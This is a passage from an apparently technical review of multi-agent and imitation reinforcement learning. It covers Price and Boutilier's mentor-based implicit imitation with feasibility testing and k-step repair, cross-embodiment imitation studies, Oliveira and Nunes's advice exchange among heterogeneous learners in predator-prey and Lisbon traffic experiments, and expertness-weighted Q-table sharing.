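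An ordinary learner soon discovers that none of its moves reach the hidden rewards. The observer discovered this about its own moves too, but it had no evidence that the mentor couldn't reach them, because the mentor walked around the outside of the obstacles and never entered the cells in question. Without the confidence test, the observer got stuck there in run after run. With c = 5 it always escaped, because its estimates of its own moves grew more certain while its estimate of the mentor's stayed vague. It did only slightly worse than the control agent, so the mentor did little harm even in a world that Price and Boutilier designed to mislead the observer.

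#### Mentors with other goals

Another maze had a long, safe route to the observer's goal and a short, dangerous one. Cells along the shortcut sent any agent that stepped on them back to the start, so a beginner that moved partly at random rarely got through. The mentor regularly used the shortcut on the way to a different goal. Both the observer and the control agent found the long route first. The observer then switched to the shortcut and almost doubled its rate of reaching the goal.

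The timing follows from the equation. Until the observer has found a reward that the shortcut leads to, the mentor's record only connects cells that have no value yet. Once the observer has reached its goal by the long route, the goal's value can spread back along the mentor's path, and the shortcut immediately looks better. If the mentor had used the shortcut only in reverse, the observer would have learned nothing useful from it unless the observer knew that moves can be undone.

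In the last experiment, the observer had to combine the behaviour of two mentors to get from location 1 to location 4. One mentor repeatedly travelled from location 3 to location 5, the other from location 2 to location 4. The observer learned much faster than the control agent by using parts of both routes and exploring the rest itself. Price and Boutilier show this with learning curves over 6,000 steps but give no figure for the gain. They also didn't test an observer with only one of the mentors, or one that combined the two in some other way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the second mentor added or whether taking the maximum was the best way to combine them.

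#### Settling for the mentor's route

In theory, a mentor can't prevent the observer from finding the best policy if the observer keeps exploring long enough. In practice, Price and Boutilier reduced exploration quickly so that the observer could benefit from the mentor early on, and they acknowledge that it may then settle on a good route rather than the best one. They argue that in a task hard enough to need a mentor, a learner on its own would probably not have found anything better.

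Price and Boutilier tested how differences between the agents' goals affect the observer's learning. Each world had a series of loops, where the mentor's best route followed the upper side and the observer's followed the lower side. They measured the average distance from a state where the two best policies differed to the nearest state where they agreed. With one exploration setting, the observer found its own best route in nine runs out of ten when this distance was 1.7 steps, but in only three out of ten when it was 3.5 or 6. More exploration raised the success rate to 100% in both harder cases. They conclude that the observer has to decide how much to explore beyond the mentor's route, rather than whether to follow the mentor.

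### Maximum or average

Tan's hunters averaged their Q-tables, which halved the value of a good move if only one of them had discovered it. Taking the maximum over the mentors avoids this loss, which would otherwise compound at every step of a route. Suppose a reward of 1 lies ten steps away, and at every step one mentor moves towards it while another turns into a dead end worth nothing. With the maximum and γ = 0.9, the start of the route has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the observer averaged the two mentors instead, each step would pass back only 45% of the value, and the start would be worth about 0.0003. That is the correct value for an agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whom to follow, but the observer can choose, so the maximum suits it better.

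Choosing a mentor state by state also doesn't lead to the circular walks that Blackmore saw in agents with combined Q-tables. The observer takes probabilities from its mentors but calculates every value itself from the values of the states that follow. Two neighbouring cells can't keep each other's values high without a reward, because each update multiplies the value by 0.9.

Taking the maximum of several estimates tends to select one that is too high. Suppose each mentor's option is really worth 5, but the observer's estimate of it is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. With one mentor, the estimate is right on average. With two, the higher estimate is 7 in three cases out of four and 3 otherwise, which averages 6. With four, the average rises to 6.75, although every option is still worth 5. The mean of the four estimates would still be 5 on average. The errors also build up,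 since each state's value depends on the values of later states. With a discount of 0.9, if every choice along a very long route added 1 to the estimate, the excess at the start would grow to almost 9.

The observer should therefore choose between two mentors if they take different paths, but pool their records if they make the same move, because both records then estimate the same probability. Price and Boutilier's equation treats every mentor as a separate option in both cases, so when mentors make the same move, it favors whichever estimate is higher by chance. The confidence test reduces this bias because the estimates most inflated by chance tend to come from the smallest samples, which also have the largest deviations. It can't remove the bias, since the observer still stores the winner's ordinary estimate.

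Taking the maximum also means that the observer learns from a mentor's successes but not from its failures. If the observer believes that a cell is worth 2 and sees a mentor go from there into a pit worth −10, the maximum is still 2. The observer knows that the pit is bad, but not which of its own actions leads there. Price and Boutilier suggest that an observer could benefit from watching a mentor fail, but they did not test this, and the augmented equation alone doesn't make it possible. The observer would have to work out which action the mentor took and correct its own estimate for that action.

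In a later paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Price and Boutilier describe an observer that combines its prior knowledge, its own data and what it infers from watching experts, instead of accepting one source and rejecting the rest. They report that this made exploration with a mentor more effective in worlds where the observer could see every state.

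## When the learner cannot do what the mentor did

Price and Boutilier's basic method works only if one of the observer's own actions has the same effect as the mentor's. If none does, the observer overestimates the value it can obtain, and it may learn more slowly than an agent without a mentor.

### A move the observer cannot copy

Suppose a mentor can move diagonally between two obstacles into a cell worth 10. The observer can move only north, south, east and west, so it needs six moves to get there by going around them. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the cell in front of the gap is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, to the observer. But the observer has seen the mentor go through the gap, so it overestimates this value as 0.9 × 10 = 9.

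The inflated value also draws the observer away from the detour, even if it knows what the detour is worth. Price and Boutilier call this lock-up. After one step along the detour, continuing is worth 5.9, while going back to the gap seems to be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the observer turns back. After two steps, the values are 6.6 and 7.3. Continuing looks better only after three steps, and the observer has to get that far by random moves.

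The confidence test can't prevent this, because it rejects mentors that the observer has too little data on. Here the observer's record of the mentor is accurate and improves each time the mentor passes. The observer's only mistake is believing that it can do what the mentor does.

### Feasibility testing

Price and Boutilier therefore have the observer check whether any of its own actions could have produced the mentor's transitions. For each of its actions a and each possible next state s′, it computes

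$$z = \frac{\left|P_o(s'|s,a) - P_m(s'|s)\right|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_o\,\sigma_o^2 + n_m\,\sigma_m^2}{n_o + n_m}}},$$

where n_o and n_m count how often the observer and the mentor made that transition, and σ_o² and σ_m² are the variances of the two estimated probabilities. A large z means that the difference is unlikely to be chance. If z exceeds a critical value for even one next state, the observer concludes that this action differs from the mentor's. If all its actions differ, it marks the mentor's move as infeasible in that state and uses only its own experience there.

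The observer assumes that it can copy the mentor until it has enough samples to test this. Price and Boutilier point out that a wrong assumption corrects itself, because the observer overestimates the value of the state, keeps returning to it, and so collects the samples needed for the test.

The number of samples depends heavily on the critical value Z. The printed formula for Z, 2α = 1 − 1/Z², seems to be another slip. Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting an action that really matches. Chebyshev's inequality gives 1/Z² = α, so a smaller risk requires a larger Z, whereas the printed formula makes Z smaller. Suppose moves always succeed, the initial guess counts as one visit to each of nine cells, and α is 5%, divided equally among the nine comparisons. Chebyshev's inequality then gives Z = 13.4. With the standard variance, the observer rules out the diagonal move once it has seen the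 mentor's move about 34 times and tried each of its own actions as often. The printed formula gives a Z of about 1, so two observations of each would be enough. Price and Boutilier also require a minimum number of samples, which would limit the errors caused by such a low threshold.

When there are several mentors, the observer applies the test before it compares values. It excludes any mentor whose move it cannot make and has no prospect of replacing, then takes the highest value among the rest.

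### K-step repair

When the observer rejects one move, it can lose the value of everything beyond it. If it already knows the detour in the example, the value in front of the gap falls from 9 to 5.3, and the observer still has a good reason to go there. If it hasn't explored the detour, then under its initial guesses each cell gets only about a tenth of the next cell's value. The value in front of the gap collapses, along with the values of all the cells leading to it, and the observer stops exploring in that direction.

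Price and Boutilier call a detour that carries the value past the break a bridge. When the observer finds that a mentor's move is infeasible, it proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether its own actions, as it currently understands them, would probably take it back to the mentor's path beyond the break within k steps. If so, a bridge exists and it can safely drop the mentor's value.
2. If not, it keeps the mentor's value for the time being, so that it has a reason to return.
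3. On each return it makes a random walk of k² steps, which takes it about k steps away on average.
4. If n such walks produce no bridge, it marks the state as irreparable and drops the mentor's value.

As a rule of thumb for grids, Price and Boutilier suggest that n should exceed 8k − 4, based on the number of cells around the edge of the search area. They used k = 3 and n = 20, which allows up to 180 search steps per state. These settings would not be enough for the six-step detour in the example, unless the mentor's path came back within reach. With k = 6, the rule requires more than 44 walks of 36 steps, or about 1,600 steps. If n is very large, the observer stays near the break so long that it does worse than an agent without a mentor.

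### Tests on grids, walls and a river

In the first experiment, the mentor crossed an open 10-by-10 grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, moving in the four compass directions. The learners could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. To copy one step east, a learner had to go north-east and then south, so its shortest route took 27 moves instead of the mentor's 18. Five per cent of moves did not go in the intended direction.

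Price and Boutilier compared an observer with feasibility testing, an observer without it, and a control agent with no mentor. The observer with the test achieved the best possible rate of reaching goals much sooner than the other two. The observer without the test had some early successes but often got stuck, and the control agent easily overtook it.

The same problem arises when the learner can make the same moves as the mentor but has different surroundings. In the second experiment, all the agents had the same four moves, but the learners faced obstacles on the mentor's path that the mentor had not. The results were much like those of the first experiment. In a harder maze, all but two of the cells on the mentor's path were blocked. The observer with the test built a parallel route alongside the blocked one, but it did only marginally better than the control agent. The observer without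 the test got stuck at a doorway, where it kept trying to follow the mentor's path into a wall.

The last experiment tested repair. A river three steps wide lay between the start and a goal with a reward of 1, and each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2. The mentor crossed by moving east, which the learners could not do. Both observers followed it into the river and lost points. The observer without repair decided that the mentor's move was infeasible and avoided the water from then on. The observer with repair kept searching despite the penalties until it found a way across, then quickly settled on the best route. The control agent found the goal only once in ten runs.

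Price and Boutilier chose these worlds to show that their remedies were needed, and they report learning curves averaged over ten runs. The experiments show that each remedy can determine whether a learner succeeds or fails, but not how often a learner would meet such conditions.

### What predicts whether a mentor will help

The benefit depends first on which states the mentor visits. Price and Boutilier distinguish states the observer has explored, states it knows only from the mentor, and states it knows nothing about. A mentor helps most when the best policy visits only a small part of a large state space and the mentor stays in that part. It adds little where the observer already has good estimates.

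The mentor's path must also connect to the region the observer has explored. When it does, any value on the path spreads quickly through states the observer knows how to cross. If the path meets neither the explored region nor a reward, it gives no guidance at first, though it may later reveal a shortcut. An observer that leaves the path by mistake can usually return if its moves are reversible. Otherwise it may have to wait for the next episode.

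Differences in ability and in reward can both make the best policy for the observer differ from the mentor's. Price and Boutilier summarise these differences in the average distance from their tests with different goals, which they call fracture. If D is the set of states where the two best policies differ, and M(s, t) is the number of moves from s to t, then

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D}\ \min_{t \notin D} M(s,t).$$

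Those tests varied only the penalties on each route, so they don't show whether fracture also predicts the effect of different abilities.

Price and Boutilier argue that many scattered differences in ability do more harm than the same number in one block, because each one can interrupt the flow of value. Yet fracture is lower for the scattered pattern, which is a reason to doubt that it reflects the harm. Five isolated states of disagreement have a fracture of 1, while five in a row on a corridor have a fracture of (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/5 = 1.8. Which pattern is worse probably depends on whether the observer can repair gaps. An observer that can build short bridges can cross five small gaps but may fail at one wide gap, whereas an observer without repair may stop at the first gap. Computing fracture also requires both agents' best policies, so a designer can use it to explain a result more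 easily than an observer can use it to choose a mentor.

### Letting the robot's own experience set the limits

Price and Boutilier's test gives a yes-or-no answer, though they suggested a graded one might work better. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gave each demonstration a learned feasibility score, so the learner could largely ignore demonstrations far beyond its abilities.

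In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) derive such a score from the robot's past experience. They train a network to compress and rebuild the robot's own transitions. The network rebuilds unfamiliar transitions badly, so a large error on a human demonstration suggests that the robot can't reproduce it. The error sets a weight between 0 and 1. A second network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and demonstrations with high weights count more in its training. The robot earns reward for transitions that this second network classifies as demonstrations.

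Price and Boutilier's observer relies on a mentor's move until its own trials rule it out. This robot does the reverse, giving little weight to a motion until it has done something similar. In a simple simulation where half the demonstrations were too fast for the learner, the average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 to 0.92 during training, while the average for the too-fast ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. The drawback is that the robot also gives a low weight at first to a feasible motion if it is unlike anything the robot has tried.

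For the main test, people recorded 30 demonstrations of reaching for an object and picking it up, including some fast and steeply tilted movements. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with a gripper then learned the task in simulation. On the real robot, the method succeeded in 30 of 40 trials. The same method without weights succeeded in 6, as did a version whose weights were designed to detect poor demonstrations instead of infeasible ones. However, the score does not account for terrain or obstacles, whereas Price and Boutilier's test could because it was applied to each state separately.

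Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) are stricter in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*. They drop every step whose feasibility falls below a threshold, and they drop the whole episode if too many such steps occur in a row. K-step repair, by contrast, is meant to save the rest of the route after a break.

Another approach is to pass on the effect of an action and let the receiver find its own way to produce it. *SPACE* (2026) compares two ways to replay one robot arm's recorded movements on another. Replaying the original commands made the second arm stray far from the path. Replaying the recorded changes of position tracked the path best when an adapter translated them into commands for the new arm. Without the adapter, a policy based on position changes failed every time because the arm did not reach far enough. *PointPilot* (2026) goes further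 and predicts how the object should move. On two arms it had not trained on, its success rate fell by 10.4 and 16.6 percentage points, compared with 11.4 and 64.7 points for a rival system, X-VLA.

### Pooling the experience of different bodies

Robots with different bodies can also share one network trained on all their transitions, as long as its input identifies the body that produced each one. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) trained such a network on data from 16 simulated walking robots, nine of them four-legged, six two-legged and one six-legged. Each robot supplied a million recorded transitions, and the network received a description of the robot's body along with each state.

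With expert data, the shared network did as well as separate ones. When 70% of the data came from early, unskilled practice, some robots gained greatly and others lost almost everything:

| Robot | Score trained alone | Score with pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, four legs | 13.76 | 52.39 |
| Badger, four legs | 15.98 | 40.53 |
| Unitree H1, two legs | 54.47 | 6.00 |
| Unitree G1, two legs | 78.93 | 0.86 |
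| Average of all 16 | 39.42 | 37.57 |

Each transition was valid for the robot that produced it, so the harm came from the shared network. Abe and colleagues found that data from different robots often pushed the network's parameters in opposing directions. Performance tended to fall most for the robots whose updates agreed least with the others', although this correlation rests on only six robots with large changes.

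Their remedy is to group robots by the layout and properties of their bodies and update the policy for one group at a time. This raised the average from 37.57 to 51.98. Part of the improvement came from the extra updates, since ungrouped training with the same number of updates reached 44.20. Grouping mainly by number of legs lowered the average to 34.45, so robots that look alike are not necessarily good sources of experience for each other. In *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues (2026) revised the groups during training and scored 52.79, compared with 48.28 for fixed groups in their own tests. The advantage was not consistent on data from experts or from whole training runs.

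*OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) uses far greater variety, training its system on simulated demonstrations for a million robot designs. The system also receives a description of each robot's joints. In new scenes with new robot bodies, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the strongest alternative.

### Checking a source's values against one's own rewards

*Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces QAvatar, a method that lets a learner use a source agent's Q-values even when the two have different states and actions. QAvatar learns to translate the learner's states and actions into the source's, choosing the translation that makes the source's Q-values agree best with the rewards and next states the learner experiences.

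The remaining disagreement is a temporal-difference error, and it determines how far the learner trusts the source. If e_own and e_source are the average errors of the two sets of Q-values, the source's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e_{\text{own}}}{e_{\text{own}} + e_{\text{source}}}.$$

When the learner's own values have an error of 3 and the source's have an error of 1, the learner gives the source a weight of 0.75. Price and Boutilier's observer favors the source that predicts the highest value, whereas this learner favors the one whose predictions best fit its own experience. The false value of 9 in front of the gap would lower the weight of the source that supplied it, because none of the learner's own moves there would confirm it.

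On five simulated tasks, QAvatar reached a set standard in 44% to 73% of the steps that a learner needed alone. In one, a robot arm learned to open a door in 48,000 steps instead of 98,000 by using values from a different arm. When the source was poor, QAvatar gave it less weight as training went on. The extra computation made training take about twice as long.

The method can use several sources, weighting each in inverse proportion to its error. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned from two others, one with its front legs disabled and one with its back legs disabled. It benefited from combining the two sources.

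## Advice between teams that learn in different ways: Oliveira and Nunes

In *Learning by Exchanging Advice*, Oliveira and Nunes (2005) studied groups of agents that have the same abilities but learn in different ways. They call these groups heterogeneous. The agents work in teams at separate places, such as road crossings in different parts of a city. The teams face similar problems and describe them in the same way, but conditions vary from place to place, and teams can influence each other only by sending messages.

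Some of the agents use Q-learning. Others use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of neural networks, tests each one, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the best. A few follow a fixed hand-written rule, so they can give advice but not use it.

These agents exchange states, actions and rewards, which all of them have however they learn. They can't copy what they have learned, as Tan's hunters did with their Q-tables, because a Q-table has no counterpart in a population of networks. Even between agents of the same type, a copied solution might not suit the receiver's environment, and it would overwrite what the receiver had learned there. Nunes (2005), in *Learning From Multiple Sources in Heterogeneous Groups of Agents*, adds that a group gains from searching in several ways at once, which copying would prevent.

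### What happens in a request

In the usual exchange, one agent asks another what to do in a particular state:

1. The advisee sends its current state to an advisor.
2. The advisor loads the settings that it saved after one of its most successful periods, works out what it would do in that state, and sends back the action.
3. The advisee either carries out the action and learns from the result, or first trains on the advice as a correct answer and then makes its own choice.

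Imitation suits a Q-learner, which can update its values whoever chose the action. An evolutionary agent judges a network by its total reward over several periods, so it can learn little from a single result. When it imitates, it trains the network to choose an action in a given state only if that action brought more reward than the agent expected.

A Q-learner that trains on the advice before acting raises the Q-value of the advised action and lowers the others. Suppose there are nine actions, and each piece of advice adds 0.09 to the advised action and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. One piece of advice then moves an action worth 0.30 ahead of a rival worth 0.34, by 0.39 to 0.33. Repeating the advice widens the gap by another 0.10, even if the action has turned out badly in the meantime. Nunes later replaced the fixed bonus with a rule that raises the advised action only to about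 the level of the best alternative, so a poor result can soon reverse the choice.

Training on a piece of advice once is often not enough to change a neural network's behaviour. The evolutionary agents therefore store advice and may train on it again at the end of a period, a step Oliveira and Nunes call advice replay. Only beginners replay advice, and only after a period that went better than the previous ones. They discard the stored advice when they change advisors. Unlike Lin's taught lessons, this advice contains only states and recommended actions, without the rewards that followed. Replaying it makes an agent more likely to copy the advisor, but the agent can't learn from it that the advisor was wrong.

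Nunes also tested batches of advice, in which the advisor sends a run of its recent steps with their rewards. A Q-learner can replay these steps as if they were its own, like the episodes that Tan's hunters exchanged. Batches usually require more communication, and they may not cover the state where the advisee needs help.

### Four stages of learning

An agent's need for advice depends on how well it is doing. Oliveira and Nunes divide training into periods called epochs and have each agent track its average reward per epoch, R_n, in several ways. Two of the measures are

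$$d_n = \alpha\,d_{n-1} + (1-\alpha)R_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_n = \max(\beta\,b_{n-1},\,R_n).$$

The first is a discounted average of past rewards. The second is the recent best reward, which decays slowly because β lies between 0.9 and 1. Suppose both are 0.40 and the agent then earns a reward of 0.20 in each of the next five epochs. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.95, the average falls to about 0.27 and the recent best to about 0.31.

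Each agent also has a self-confidence value, which it multiplies by a number slightly above 1 when it does well compared with its peers and slightly below 1 when it does badly. With a factor of 1.05, one good epoch raises the value by 5%, and ten in a row raise it by 63%. An agent needs a certain level of self-confidence to change stage, so a single lucky epoch is not enough.

| Stage | Use of advice |
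|---|---|
| Exploration | None, until the agent's own learning levels off |
| Novice | Asks about every action in an epoch and keeps the same advisor for long periods |
| Stable | Asks about particular states and may use a different advisor for each |
| Expert | Asks only when the advice looks much better than its own choice, and otherwise explores alone |

A novice becomes stable when its discounted average exceeds a set fraction of the best agent's. If the fraction is 0.9 and the best agent averages 0.40, the novice needs more than 0.36. Novices learn faster from advice and more slowly from their own rewards. When one agent finds a better solution, the others can drop back a stage and start learning from it.

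The thesis revises these rules to account for how much the best agent's results vary. An agent more than two standard deviations below the best is a novice, and one within one standard deviation is meant to count as an expert. These margins shrink while an agent's performance stays flat, so an agent stuck slightly below the best eventually asks for help again.

### Deciding when to ask and whom to trust

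Stable and expert agents need a criterion for when to ask for advice. In the predator-prey experiments, an agent asked when it was uncertain, meaning that its best few actions had nearly equal scores. This test is easy to compute, but it misses agents that are confidently wrong and wastes a request when the actions really are equally good.

In the traffic experiments, an agent i asked when an advisor j announced a higher reward for the current state than the agent itself expected:

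$$\text{tolerance}\times r_j(s) > r_i(s).$$

The tolerance was 1.0 for stable agents and 0.9 for experts. If an advisor announces 0.40, a stable agent that expects 0.37 will ask for advice, but an expert with the same expectation will not, because 0.9 × 0.40 is 0.36, which is below 0.37.

The agent then chooses the advisor with the highest product of announced reward, trust and a role discount. Trust reflects how reliable the advisor's past promises were. The role discount is 1.0 for an advisor with the same role in its team and 0.7 for any other. The role discount matters because two predators may catch a prey by closing in from opposite sides, and a predator that copies the wrong one ends up on the same side as its partner.

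Suppose a stable agent expects a reward of 0.30 in its current state and has three possible advisors:

| Advisor | Announced reward | Trust | Role discount | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 |

All three announce more than 0.30, so the agent asks for advice, and it chooses B although B promises the least. If it follows B's advice and receives 0.32, it has earned 80% of what B announced. At the end of the epoch, it updates its trust in B from the n pieces of advice it received:

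$$\text{trust} \leftarrow \alpha\,\text{trust} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{\text{reward received}}{\text{reward announced}}.$$

With α = 0.7 and this one piece of advice, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.87. The thesis defines trust in words as the reward achieved divided by the reward claimed, but the formulas in both the chapter and the thesis invert this ratio. They are probably mistakes, since they would raise trust to about 1.0 after a disappointing result.

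Another weakness of the trigger is that it ignores trust. If A were the only advisor, the agent would still ask, since 0.50 is more than 0.30. But A's advice has brought only half of what A promised, so the agent should expect about 0.25, less than it could earn by itself. Comparing the product with the agent's own expectation would avoid this.

Trust can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. The advisee may be unable to reproduce the advisor's behaviour, for example because its network is too simple. Nunes therefore measures what he calls learnability, the share of advised states in which the advisee's own choice matches the advisor's. If their choices rarely match, a poor result is weak evidence against the advisor.

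### Why a busy traffic light looks like a bad advisor

A traffic light with few cars earns high rewards almost whatever it does, while one with more traffic than its roads can carry earns low rewards even if it makes the best choices. Other lights can cause this overload by sending all their traffic to the same crossing. If agents choose advisors by reward, they will tend to ask the quiet light for advice and ignore the busy one, although the busy one has more experience of the situations in which they need help.

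*On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2003) describes the first version of the method, which had a simpler rule. An agent asked for advice when its average reward was below about 80% of the best reward any other agent had reported. Some agents had the best scores because they had, by luck, never seen heavy traffic. Other agents asked them what to do in a traffic jam, and their advice made things worse. Well into training, some Q-learners were advising on states that they had never visited.

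Self-confidence helps when conditions worsen everywhere, such as during rush hour, because an agent that compares itself with its peers can see that they are doing worse too, but it doesn't help when only one crossing is congested. Trust has the same limitation. If a busy light follows good advice from a quiet one, it will receive less reward than the quiet light announced, and will trust that light less even though the advice was sound. Price and Boutilier's observer avoids such comparisons by using its own reward function, which it must know in advance.

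Nunes's remedy in the thesis was to adjust the reward. A team's reward for an epoch is 1 − t/10, where t is the average number of seconds that cars spend standing still. When more than 40 cars enter in five minutes, the divisor increases in proportion. With 60 cars it is 15, so an average of 9 seconds earns 0.4 instead of the 0.1 it would earn in light traffic. Nunes also compared agents over simulated weeks, so that every agent's average included both busy and quiet hours. These corrections require a designer who knows what makes one place harder than another.

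### Hunting with advice

Oliveira and Nunes first tested the method on pairs of predators, each pair chasing one prey on a grid whose edges wrap around. The prey fled from the nearest predator but stood still one turn in ten. Predators received a reward of 1 for a capture and up to 0.1 for being close, and a quarter of each predator's total reward came from its partner's results. Two grids had Q-learners and two had evolutionary agents, and some tests added a fifth with predators that always headed straight for the prey.

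Each of the 11 runs had 9,000 epochs of training, followed by 1,000 test epochs without learning or advice. The table gives the average test reward of the best team of each type:

| Grid and learner | No advice | Advice from same type | Advice from both types | Fixed-rule advisors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, Q-learning | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.401 |
| 10 × 10, evolutionary | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.404 |
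| 20 × 20, Q-learning | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.230 | 0.239 |
| 20 × 20, evolutionary | 0.233 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.241 |

Advice mainly helped whichever type of agent did worse alone. On the small grid, the Q-learners had learned to drive the prey towards each other, and the evolutionary agents caught up by asking them for advice. On the large grid, where such teamwork was harder, the Q-learners were behind and gained 15% from mixed advice. The stronger type gained little or nothing, and advisees seldom did better than their advisors.

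The thesis tested the idea again on a 15-by-15 grid, with a third type of learner that evolves small computer programs. With advice from fixed-rule predators and from agents of their own type, the evolutionary networks improved from 0.058 to 0.082 and the Q-learners from 0.016 to 0.079. The evolved programs hardly changed, from 0.067 to 0.069. The fixed-rule predators scored about 0.068, so this time two types of learner clearly surpassed them. These learners quickly learned to approach the prey from the fixed-rule predators' advice, then stopped asking them and turned to other learners. Many learned to surround the prey, which in one typical case took 7 turns instead of about 20.

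Agents that take advice receive more data, which could by itself explain the gain. Nunes estimated that an agent with one advisor received at most twice as much data as an agent learning alone, so he compared advised agents halfway through training with unadvised agents at the end. The advised Q-learners and evolutionary networks still performed better.

But the thesis does not support the idea that agents benefit from learning in different ways. Q-learners that could ask only other Q-learners reached 0.079, compared with 0.078 in a mixed group, and the evolutionary networks reached 0.078 in both kinds of group. The mixed group mainly helped the Q-learners improve sooner. Nunes thinks that agents with any kind of advice were already close to the best possible performance, which would leave little for a mixed group to add. The Q-learners' result also shows that agents that do badly alone can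 help each other without an expert, because each can pass on its few successes.

### Controlling traffic in Lisbon

In the traffic experiment, Oliveira and Nunes used counts of cars on some of Lisbon's busiest avenues over 15 days in June 2002. Every 20 simulated seconds, each agent set the lights at its crossing to green for either the north-south or the east-west lanes. It observed how full the lanes were, whether cars were arriving, and how long the lights had stayed the same. Three quarters of its reward depended on waiting times at its own crossing and the rest on waiting times across its whole location. Agents imitated the advice they received. They trained for 10,000 epochs of one simulated hour each, and the test lasted 500 epochs.

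| Crossings per location and learner | Average alone | Average with advice |
|---|---|---|
| One, Q-learning | 0.381 | 0.387 |
| One, evolutionary | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| Two, Q-learning | 0.306 | 0.301 |
| Two, evolutionary | 0.228 | 0.246 |

The weaker type gained most again. Its results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 0.051 to 0.015 at single crossings and from 0.070 to 0.032 at linked ones. Advice helped less at linked crossings, where two agents have to coordinate. Even with advice, the evolutionary agents scored less than half as high as the Q-learners on the part of the reward that measured the whole location. Oliveira and Nunes conclude that the evolutionary agents had not learned common strategies.

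### Escaping one local maximum and settling in another

A local maximum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Advice can help an agent escape a local maximum by recommending actions that its own search would not reach. In the 2003 traffic trials, agents without advice sometimes reduced their exploration too early and stayed at a poor solution for the rest of the run, which rarely happened to agents with advice. In one trial, an agent that searched by making random changes to its network suddenly found a much better solution. Within a few epochs, its advice raised the performance of two other agents, one of them a Q-learner, by more than 10%.

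The same influence can keep agents from finding a better solution than the advisor's. At the linked crossings in Lisbon, the best evolutionary agents scored 0.33 when they trained alone, slightly above the best Q-learners at 0.32. With advice, the evolutionary agents' average score rose but their best fell to 0.30, because advice drew them towards the Q-learners' solutions before they could find better ones of their own. A designer might accept this if every crossing has to work reasonably well, but might not if they can train many agents and keep only the best.

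How an agent uses advice can matter more than whether the advice is good. In the thesis, the clearest example is a group of Q-learners that trained on each piece of advice as soon as it arrived. They scored 0.017, almost the same as without advice, even though they asked for advice on most of their moves throughout training. Nunes explains that they repeatedly received the same advice for the same situations and their neural networks extended it to similar ones, so they settled on one policy early and stopped exploring. The same correction worked when the agents stored the advice and trained on it later in large, varied sets, and they scored 0.073. Agents that imitated the advice and learned from the results scored 0.076.

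The learning stages are partly a response to this problem, since they return experts to independent exploration. But an agent becomes an expert by matching the best solution known so far, and by then it may have given up a different approach that would have led to a better solution.

### Weighting Q-tables by expertness

If all the agents use Q-learning, they can share whole tables, and the question of trust becomes how much weight to give each table. Tan's hunters took a plain average. Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpour and Nakano (2001), in *Cooperative Q-learning*, instead had each agent learn only from agents more expert than itself. If e_i is the expertness of agent i, the weight that it gives to the table of a more expert agent j is

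$$W_{ij} = \alpha\,\frac{e_j - e_i}{\sum_{k}(e_k - e_i)},$$

where the sum should include only the more expert agents, so that the weights add up correctly. The agent gives its own table the remaining weight, 1 − α. The most expert agent has nobody to learn from and should keep its table as it is.

Suppose three agents have expertness values of 10, 30 and 60, and α is 0.7, as in the experiments. The least expert agent differs from the other two by 20 and 50. It gives its own table a weight of 0.3, the second agent's 0.7 × 20/70 = 0.2, and the third agent's 0.7 × 50/70 = 0.5. If their values for some move are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, its new value is 0.48, compared with 0.4 for a plain average. The most expert agent keeps its value of 0.8.

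The difficulty is measuring expertness. The obvious measure is the sum of all rewards and punishments, but this worked badly. In the test, three hunters practised separately, with the first getting six trials for every three of the second and one of the third. A hunter was punished for every move that did not capture the prey, so the most experienced hunter had also collected the most punishments and looked like the least expert. Measures that counted only rewards, only punishments, or the size of both regardless of sign gave better results:

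| Measure of expertness | Prey moves randomly | Prey flees |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | −2.7% | −7.6% |
| Rewards minus punishments | −15.3% | −51.2% |
| Rewards only | +9.9% | +14.2% |
| Punishments only | +8.3% | +14.4% |
| Size of both | +7.6% | +13.9% |

The figures measure improvement over hunters that learned alone. In a second test, pairs of simulated robots learned to push an object to a target. They needed 25 to 28 moves without sharing, 25 to 27 with plain averaging, and 20 to 23 with weighting.

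Counting failures as experience works only early in learning. Ahmadabadi and Asadpour found that once the skilled hunters had learned to catch the prey quickly, they received few new punishments, while the unskilled hunters kept receiving them. The unskilled hunters were then rated as more expert, the skilled ones began to learn from them, and the group's performance fell. The hunters therefore had to stop sharing once they had learned the task.

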